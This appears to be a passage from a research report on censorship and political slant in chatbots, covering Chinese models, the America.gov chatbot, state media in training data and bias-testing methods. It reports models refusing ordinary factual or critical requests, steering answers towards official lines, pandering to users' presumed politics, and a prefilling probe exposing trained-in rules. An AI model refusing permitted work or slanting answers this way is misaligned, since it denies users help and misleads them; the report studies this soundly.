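The researchers asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). In most cases they asked a model each question in 100 separate conversations.

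When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. (CEIAS gives the range for Chinese models as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM.) Refusal rates for the American models ran from zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8 percent for the uncensored Llama 2. An uncensored model may have had the highest rate in this group because Pan and Xu counted any short answer with a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not know" as a refusal, even if the model simply lacked the information.

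The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, and in some cases less accurate. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan refused to answer more often than any other model, but its rate of completely inaccurate answers, 8 percent, was similar to that of the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship didn't mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

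The second answer looks like deliberate evasion. The first could be a guess by a model trained on almost no text about Liu, since censors have removed so much about him from the Chinese web.

Pan and Xu checked whether something other than government rules could explain the gap, such as Chinese models being weaker or their makers serving customers with different tastes. If so, Chinese models should also do badly on less sensitive questions. But on 30 such questions, about subjects that China's censored search engine Baidu covers openly, the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

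They also compared languages to see whether the training text was responsible. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. This check is less convincing than the first, because a model that never read about a banned protest during training would know nothing about it in English either.

ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one whose version dated from before the rules took effect in August 2023. That fits with the rules causing refusals, but it's only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

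The regulator's statements are more direct evidence. When reporting on an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator said that companies including 360 had made their models more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the exact rates don't describe today's chatbots. The tests also used the interface for software developers. When Pan and Xu tested the companies' own sites by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes ended the conversation and deleted it.

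### Newer Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measures how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, rather than how often it refuses to answer. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as four American models did. That ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers were, because it would be the same whether the American models had echoed 1 percent of the narratives or 10 percent.

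NIST's next evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found that Moonshot's model, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. NIST had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so scores from the two evaluations can't be compared directly.

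These evaluations have a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the centre to study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be sound, but a test for Chinese narratives alone can't detect an American slant.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested the chatbots that ordinary users see. *Controlling information in the age of AI* covers DeepSeek V3, Ernie and Qwen, using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The testers set their accounts' location to New York and the language to Chinese. When they asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, several names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the chatbot began to write "Liu". The model had already started to produce the name, so an output filter must have removed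 the answer.

During a July 2025 scandal over lead poisoning in children, DeepSeek answered questions about it by assuring users that the government was investigating. When asked about China's rank in RSF's press freedom index, Ernie called RSF a "Western political instrument". RSF's article gives examples like these but no counts.

RSF also found nearly identical answers in Chinese, English, French and Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with Kimi's much lower score in English. But the tests covered different models and questions, and RSF used the companies' own chatbots, whose filters may work in any language.

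Colville and colleagues, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies. Some were original Chinese models, and others were models that developers elsewhere had built on them. None was completely free of what the report calls information guidance, meaning answers that steer the user towards the official view. The team usually judged the answers by reading them and repeated a question up to three times if an answer seemed doubtful, so the finding has no error rate.

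A comparison of two Qwen models suggests that newer models aren't necessarily less censored. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages. Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, and in English it aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Qwen3 was less slanted in Thai and Hindi, where it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

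Some answers steer the reader without refusing. Qwen2.5's answer about China's international reputation listed achievements at length, confined the criticisms to a single heading and put the government's response both before and after them. An audit that counts only refusals would record this as a normal answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a change from refusing to this kind of steering in models that handle images.

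To find out whether Qwen3 had been deliberately taught such habits, Colville and colleagues wrote the first lines of its private reasoning for it, saying that it needed to remember its fine-tuning about China and follow certain rules. The model continued with rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive." As with the instructions that Arya listed, it may have made these up to fit the opening. But when the China Media Project did the same for the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the model produced rules about being "neutral and objective", according to CEIAS. The model had evidently learned to treat China differently, even if it invented the wording of the rules.

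When the researchers ran Kimi K2 Thinking without internet access, it followed the official Chinese line on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. Moonshot's international chatbot, which runs the same model but can search the web, gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began an answer based on foreign sources and then replaced it with a refusal. Web search can apparently reduce a slant from training, unless a filter blocks the answer.

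The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service has also tested DeepSeek. In its 2026 report, summarised by the American think tank CEPA, the service warns that the model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" in answers about Estonia's security, though an intelligence service has its own reasons for publicising such answers. DeepSeek's answer about the killings of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha referred vaguely to international concern and included the claim that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

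### Official language in answers about other countries

The Estonian report led CEIAS to try a larger test. In April 2026, its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from national cuisine to surveillance. Anthropic's Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much irrelevant material about China had displaced discussion of the country in question. CEIAS names no outside funder for the work.

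Asked how Australia views the international order, for instance, Kimi K2.5 spent one sentence on Australia and then praised the leadership of the Communist Party of China. In English, and leaving Taiwan out, 551 of 5,760 answers scored 2 or 3. That's just under 10 percent, but the problem was concentrated in a few subjects. On the ten worst topics, the share of such answers was:

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
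|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

How often answers drifted to China depended on the subject of the question, regardless of whether the country in question was friendly or hostile to China. On how a country treats its political opposition, 23 percent of the English answers and 65 percent of the Mandarin ones drifted. Answers about cuisine, geography and most economic subjects stayed on topic, except when the question was about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, for example, Qwen first declared the island an inalienable part of China.

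Qwen's overall score is low, but it failed 86 percent of the time when asked in English about each country's policy on Taiwan. That question accounts for more than half of its failures on the ten topics.

CEIAS suspects that sensitive keywords trigger these answers. The fine-tuning experiments suggest another explanation, because training a model on a narrow set of political answers often changes its answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. A company that trains its model to recite the official position on human rights in China could easily end up with a model that also recites the official position when asked about Estonia.

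CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and relied on a single AI judge, which weakens the test. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. The results describe what OpenRouter's users got in April 2026 and may not match Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own apps. But hosting differences can't easily explain why the same models did so much worse in Mandarin.

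### Retraining a Chinese model

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone who dislikes their political slant can try to remove it by fine-tuning, which might be called counter-tuning. The best-known example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the search company Perplexity fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity released it in 2025 and named it after the year of American independence.

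Colville and colleagues found that no attempt to retrain or "de-censor" a Chinese model had removed the official guidance entirely. Some developers had concentrated on eliminating refusals, which does not correct fluent but one-sided answers. They also mention cases where censorship returned when someone compressed a retrained model to fit on a smaller computer. A developer could therefore find no censorship in the full model while users run a compressed copy that is censored.

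The base model's politics can resurface in other models too. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it replied in Chinese, and in one answer said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslims, runs on DeepSeek's V3. When researchers asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer in English. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

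These two developers wanted better Japanese and Islamic advice, not a different view of China, so their models are weak evidence of what a determined effort to change that view could achieve. The general result is a reason to doubt that Perplexity removed all of the original slant from R1 1776, but it doesn't measure how much remains.

Retraining can also replace one government's line with another's. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. In English it described reports of Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Indian companies' versions of DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

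### Alice and the war in Ukraine

The best evidence on Yandex's assistant Alice comes from Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodsky. In January 2026 it published a test of six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, using seven questions based on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Nilsson-Julien reports the results for Euronews in *Russia's war in Ukraine* but does not name a funder.

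Alice mostly refused to answer in English and mainly gave pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. In Ukrainian, it mostly did one or the other. When the testers asked in English whether Russia's opponents had staged the Bucha massacre, Alice first gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. Evidently, the underlying model could produce the correct answer, and a later check removed it.

DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian. In Russian, it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of seven answers (29 percent) and gave misleading facts in one other (14 percent). China's rules don't obviously require a chatbot to defend Russia, so DeepSeek may have picked up these claims from Russian text on the web.

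The four American chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) were generally reliable, and ChatGPT was the most accurate. Policy Genome accused them of "false balance" in some answers. Grok called the question of who provoked the war "highly contentious". Seven questions are enough to show that Alice's answers change with the language, but too few to rank the other chatbots with any confidence.

### America.gov

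On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a website to help Americans find government information and services. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. Reporters soon found that its answers contradicted him. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot said official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election, that recent warming came largely from human emissions, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

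While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began refusing some of these questions as political. It also declined to discuss whether Congress had impeached Trump or a court had convicted him of felonies.

According to the headline on Weissert's article, the White House made the chatbot stop, but the cause is unknown. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes a much less consistent change. On the morning after the launch, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting direct answers again. On the day it refused questions about the election, the chatbot also rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

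David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz there could be innocent explanations. A model may treat a factual question about an election as borderline too political, so whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat such questions differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for evaluating AI, said chance could be responsible, but the chatbot's guardrails might also be "shaping the output to be ideologically aligned" with the president's wishes.

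The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Somebody may have tightened an instruction against political commentary and then relaxed it, but the same pattern could arise without any intervention. Refusing to discuss the election is also different from endorsing Trump's version of it, which no report describes the chatbot doing. The government runs the America.gov chatbot, but this evidence does not clearly show that it is state-aligned.

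### State media in everyone's training data

A government can also influence models it has no authority over. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports for Fortune that Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-scripted text in a public training collection. Its share of the Chinese-language documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, well above the collection's average. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded official sites would miss most of them.

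OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, but it probably includes text from Chinese state media. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from those outlets, their models completed it between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time.

Waight and colleagues then asked these models questions about China's leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be more favourable about half the time. According to Osmonbekov, it was more favourable in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer models and found the same pattern.

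Some of this difference could reflect what Chinese speakers write without direction from the state. In the training experiment on Llama 2, ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable to the government, though state-scripted news had a stronger effect. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free, but other differences between the countries could contribute to this correlation.

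NIST compares DeepSeek with American models, which may themselves reflect some of Beijing's influence. The comparison could therefore understate how far DeepSeek's answers are from those of a model trained without state media.

American models also sometimes refuse to criticise foreign rulers, apparently for a different reason. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Trump. One of Llama's refusals included the explanation that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia.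 Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid this behaviour.

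## Tests of political slant and why they disagree

Two published tests of Gab's chatbot Arya reached opposite results. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in late 2025, Arya was the most conservative. In a Washington Post test of six models, described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The tests differed in almost every respect, which shows how much a measured slant depends on the method.

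### How the two tests worked

Brookings used two quizzes written for people. The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The Pew Research Center's typology has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The testers put each question in a new chat window, asked for a sense of the chatbot's preferences and told it to choose one of the listed answers. If it refused, they repeated the demand up to five times. They ran each question three times and entered the most common answer into the quiz, or the middle one if all three differed.

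Arya scored at the conservative end of Pew's scale and was the most conservative chatbot on both axes of the Political Compass. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. But on 42.5 percent of the questions, its three answers weren't all the same, and it sometimes garbled them into strings such as "agreeStrongly". This inconsistency probably doesn't explain the conservative result, because random answers would have put Arya near the middle.

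The Post took its 30 questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The questions covered subjects such as the death penalty and the electoral college, and the models answered in their own words. The Post queried the models through their APIs with its own system prompt, which began "Write no more than 30 words. Write at the 9th grade level." A reporter marked the phrases in each answer that supported left-leaning or right-leaning positions. The Post then asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the answers. The model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

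| Chatbot | Brookings, fixed answers | Schaul, answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | Most conservative on the Political Compass; "faith and flag conservative" on Pew's quiz | 50% |
| Truth Search | Left of centre on the Political Compass; "outsider left" on Pew's quiz | Not tested |
| Grok | Further right than in earlier tests on the Political Compass; "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz | 40% |
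| ChatGPT | Left-leaning | 80% |
| Gemini | Refused to answer | 7% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% |

The percentages appear in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, which also gives 43 percent for Claude. The tests gave consistent results for ChatGPT, which leaned left, and in a way for Gemini, which refused to answer the quizzes and gave the Post both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok gave the Post more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were left-only. Its answer on transgender rights was wholly right-leaning and matched Musk's public position.

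The 12-to-1 figure for Arya is puzzling. If half of its 30 answers were left-only, that makes 15, and no whole number of right-leaning answers gives a ratio of 12 to 1. The Post may have counted all the repeats, or it may have meant that Arya gave 12 more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, which would be 15 against 3. Arya leaned left on either reading, but on the second the ratio is only five to one.

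### Possible explanations for Arya's results

The most likely explanation is that the Post tested Arya without some of Gab's instructions. Arya had earlier listed political instructions when users prompted it to. Brookings used the chat window, where any such instructions would apply, while the Post used the API with its own system prompt. If most of Arya's slant comes from Gab's prompt, and Gab doesn't add that prompt to API requests, the Post measured the underlying model's default slant. The New York Times found a similar difference between the public Grok and the version for businesses. Gab didn't respond to the Post, so what its API adds is unknown. Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, which would have carried over to the API, but its only evidence was the chatbot's answers.

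Gab may also have changed Arya in the more than half a year between the tests. A small company that switches base models could easily lose a slant it had trained into the old one. The Decoder gives version numbers for the other five models in the Post's test but not for Arya.

The format of the answers clearly affects the results, though it's less clear that it could turn a conservative chatbot into a liberal one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed its conditions in stages. The share of left-only answers fell each time:

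| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's full system prompt | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A model that has only 30 words must often leave out one side. But the limit doesn't determine which side, and a chatbot with conservative instructions should have used its 30 words for the conservative case. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title also seemed to matter, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, though that effect was within the margin of error.

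The fringe questions could explain more of Arya's result. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, and the Post scored "no" as left-leaning, so a model that faithfully imitated an ordinary Republican would have scored as liberal on it. The rerun kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Its percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions met that standard. The other 11 could account for most of Arya's left-only answers, but the rerun didn't include Arya.

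The rerun still found a left lean in ChatGPT under a stricter scoring, based on whether an answer preferred one side. Of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, 73 percent leaned at least slightly left, though most of them also gave right-leaning arguments proper consideration. For Claude the figure was about 30 percent. Two AI models did this scoring, and humans checked samples.

Misclassification is the least likely explanation. Models can be poor judges of politics. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that they often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning and recognised 19 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. But a person classified the answers behind the Post's main results, and in the rerun a newer model agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels. The person and the model applied the scoring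 rule consistently, so the weakness is in the rule itself.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations on Arya. The missing prompt fits best because it explains the direction and size of the change, but a new version of Arya would explain both equally well.

### The case against forced choices

Well before Brookings ran its test, researchers had criticised the kind of quiz it used. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, ten of which pushed the model to pick one of the four answers. They then gave the quiz to ten models to see how much this pushing affected the answers.

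Without pressure, every model often failed to choose, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The researchers raised the pressure in steps, eventually telling the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 then mostly gave valid answers, while GPT-4 almost never did. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion. An answer that a model gives only under such pressure is poor evidence of what ordinary users see.

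This criticism applies less to a chatbot whose maker wants it to take sides. Arya's willingness to rate Democrats at 20 is informative because the other chatbots wouldn't do anything similar. A forced choice is a reasonable test of whether a maker has removed a model's reluctance to take sides, but a poor test of what the model writes when a user asks for help with an essay on immigration.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model the same questions with ten slightly different openings, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but each one's position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside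 marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

When the researchers asked for a blog post or a podcast speech instead, the two models reversed their position on roughly one statement in three. Every reversal went from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that the fixed answers had encouraged the models to agree. Around two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were towards the right. Arya's results differ in the opposite direction, so this study doesn't help to explain them. The study used models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may reverse their positions less often.

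Two quizzes can also give conflicting results for the same model, as they did for Grok in the Brookings test. Either score alone would have been misleading.

### Measuring slant in ordinary writing

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough alternative, and it is based on what people really ask chatbots. The researchers collected 1.77 million opening messages from users' conversations with chatbots and picked out the requests for help with writing about politics. They replaced the subject of each request with a blank and kept the typing errors, which gave 3,916 templates. They then combined the templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This produced 2.49 million prompts, of which they used a sample of 636,000.

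Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified each text on a five-point scale from only favourable to only unfavourable, with a separate category for refusals. It scored 0.77 against 500 texts that people had labelled, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. It mostly erred by confusing "only" with "mostly", and almost never mistook support for opposition. A slant on this test is a consistent stance across a thousand differently worded requests, so one odd phrase can't produce it.

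When the prompt was neutral, all eight models had a majority stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. Often that stance was a balanced one. GPT-4o mini, for example, rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion but consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. The models were also very similar to each other. The clearest exception was Alibaba's Qwen, which often wrote favourably about China's political system while the others leaned negative. The overall similarity is encouraging for anyone testing purpose-built models, because a deliberate slant on a few subjects should stand out by comparison.

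The researchers measured partisanship by comparing the models with American voters on 20 of the issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. They sometimes went further than either party's voters. For example, they mostly opposed the death penalty, which Democrats are split on. But the voter data came from volunteers on a quiz website, and 20 issues may not represent American politics.

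The method also shows how far a user can steer a model. GPT-4o mini consistently wrote favourably when asked to on 167 of the 212 issues, and unfavourably on 197. It often added an unrequested mention of the other side. The more strongly a model favoured something by default, the harder it was to make the model argue against it. A purpose-built model could respond normally to neutral requests and show its slant only by doing a worse job when asked to write for one side. IssueBench could detect that slant where a quiz couldn't.

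Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, adapted the method to 60 issues involving China and the United States. DeepSeek's texts about Chinese issues were wholly favourable 11 percent of the time in English and 30 percent in Chinese. For Meta's Llama the figures were 7 and 17 percent. The language of the prompt made slightly more difference overall than the country of the developer, whereas Pan and Xu found in their audit of refusals that the developer's country mattered much more. The two results are compatible, since a company can train a model to refuse in any language while the texts it does write still reflect those it learned from. An audit in English alone would have missed much of the slant by either measure.

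### Asking people what looks slanted

Classifiers apply a rule that somebody chose. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead asked the public to judge slant, in the survey of more than 10,000 Americans that covered 24 models, including Grok. People compared two answers at a time without seeing the models' names. The comparisons produced 180,126 ratings, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The Post later took its questions from this study and shortened the answers.

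*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The agreement between the parties is the study's main strength, because Democrats had no obvious reason to call a neutral answer left-wing. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Musk's xAI ranked second to OpenAI for perceived slant in this round and first in a later one.

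These raters saw DeepSeek's models as neutral on average, yet its newer V4 Pro gave left-only answers to 70 percent of the same questions in the Post's test. The two tests used different models and answers of different lengths. The Post also counted arguments, while the survey recorded impressions, and a reader may find a one-sided answer fair if its tone is mild.

The researchers acknowledge that perception has limits as a measure. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they say they measured how models look to users, not what companies intended. Hall also told Harrison that an answer people find neutral may not be correct. Purpose-built models pose a further problem, because someone who has never heard of an event won't notice that a chatbot left it out, so a skilful slant could score as neutral.

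Telling models to be neutral made their answers look less slanted, and people in both parties rated unslanted answers as better. Hall advises Meta, which makes one of the model families tested, though he says his advising is unrelated to the research.

### Tests by the companies themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own evaluations in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

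- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 improved on earlier models by about 30 percent. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced more.

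OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the figure could be tiny even if a large share of the political answers were slanted. The evaluation also leaves out web search, so it wouldn't have caught a slant like the one in Truth Search's sources.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the model pairs of similar requests from opposing political sides and compares the quality of its help. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97 percent of the time by this measure, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. A model could do perfectly on this test and badly on the Post's if it wrote equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, but gave only the case for the tax when somebody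 asked a short question about it.

Hall objects to companies grading themselves. In the Free Systems post, he argues that a model with a political bias may not detect it in its own answers, that models' ratings often differ from those of Americans, and that the public won't trust the results. Brookings adds that outsiders can't tell how the companies developed their tests or whether anyone can game them.

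The second complaint applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which published its code and results in which two competitors' models beat its own. Anthropic also repeated part of its test with GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted an evasive reply as even-handed and Claude didn't. But GPT-5 isn't an independent standard if it and Claude learned from similar text. Anthropic also trains Claude to treat both sides alike, which is the quality its test measures. The company concedes, in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

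Self-testing is barely a concern for chatbots like Arya, because a maker who wants a slant has no reason to hide a high score. Torba advertised Arya's position on the Political Compass as a selling point.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

All these tests try to measure a model's usual position, but research suggests that many models don't have a very firm one. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for instance with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change of words alone reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones.

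Reversals were more common with fixed answers (24 percent for the open-weight models) than in free text (about 10 percent). The free-text figure ranged from 8 to 20 percent depending on which AI judged the answers. The open-weight models' answers fell on the same side in both formats 71 percent of the time, so changing the format often changes the result.

Building an assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services, moved the answers more than changing the vocabulary did. Some of that movement may be agreement with the assumption rather than a change of position on policy. Answers also shifted towards the user's stated politics, which the researchers call ideological mimicry. Depending on the model, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, age, gender and education made little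 difference.

Chatbots can adapt their answers to a user's politics even when the user doesn't state them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), simulated users with various political outlooks talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

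Results can vary widely even within a single quiz. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass test as 200,000 invented people. The largest models' results covered up to 49 percent of the chart. When the researchers added right-wing authoritarian cues to the descriptions, every model moved toward the authoritarian right, but left-libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics.

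This makes a purpose-built model's score harder to interpret. A chatbot might look conservative because its maker built it that way, or because the tester's wording made the user sound conservative. A model with a strong partisan slant should keep its position when a liberal asks, while one with a weak slant may change its answers. The Brookings and Post tests could not show this difference because both used only one wording of each question and gave no information about the user.

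### What a sound test would need

A test of a purpose-built model should begin with the app or website that its users have, and record the date and version. The tester should then put the same questions to the model through its API on the same day. For Arya, this comparison would be more informative than any new quiz. If the slant disappears in the API, it probably comes from the maker's instructions or the software around the model. If it remains, training is a likelier source, unless the maker adds hidden instructions to API requests.

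A test of slant also needs a baseline. Mainstream models lean left on most of these measures, so a maker could move one a long way to the right and still leave it left of centre. Truth Search uses Perplexity's engine, but Brookings didn't compare the two products' quiz scores, so its results don't show whether Truth Search's maker changed the politics of the answers. If testers know the base model, they should run it alongside the finished product. Otherwise, they can use several ordinary chatbots as the baseline.

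The questions should cover current disputes on which the tester knows what each party's voters think, as well as the subjects the model's maker cares about. A quiz on taxes and abortion wouldn't reveal that Arya had instructions about the Holocaust. Some questions should have fixed answers, which are easy to compare, but most should be ordinary requests with no word limit. Each question should be worded from both sides and come from a liberal, a conservative and a user who gives no hint of their politics. Some conversations should run for several turns.

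The work is manageable. Asking 30 questions in two wordings, as three kinds of user, five times each, produces 900 answers, or 3,600 if the tester uses both formats and both the app and the API. The LessWrong rerun used AI judges to score more than 1,000 answers. To show how often the AI judges are wrong and in which direction, people from both parties should label a large enough sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

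Researchers should report the spread of answers as well as the average, and count refusals separately. Arya's three tries at each quiz question were too few to show how widely its answers vary.

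## Whether people use them, and whether they want to

Random-sample surveys are the best guide to how many people use a chatbot. Outside firms' estimates of web traffic and app use are less reliable, and makers' statements about their own products are the least reliable. But the surveys cover only the best-known chatbots, and the only ones among them built to hold an ideology are Grok and, in one survey, DeepSeek. For Arya, Bible Chat and the rest, only outside estimates and makers' statements are available.

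### Grok among the big chatbots

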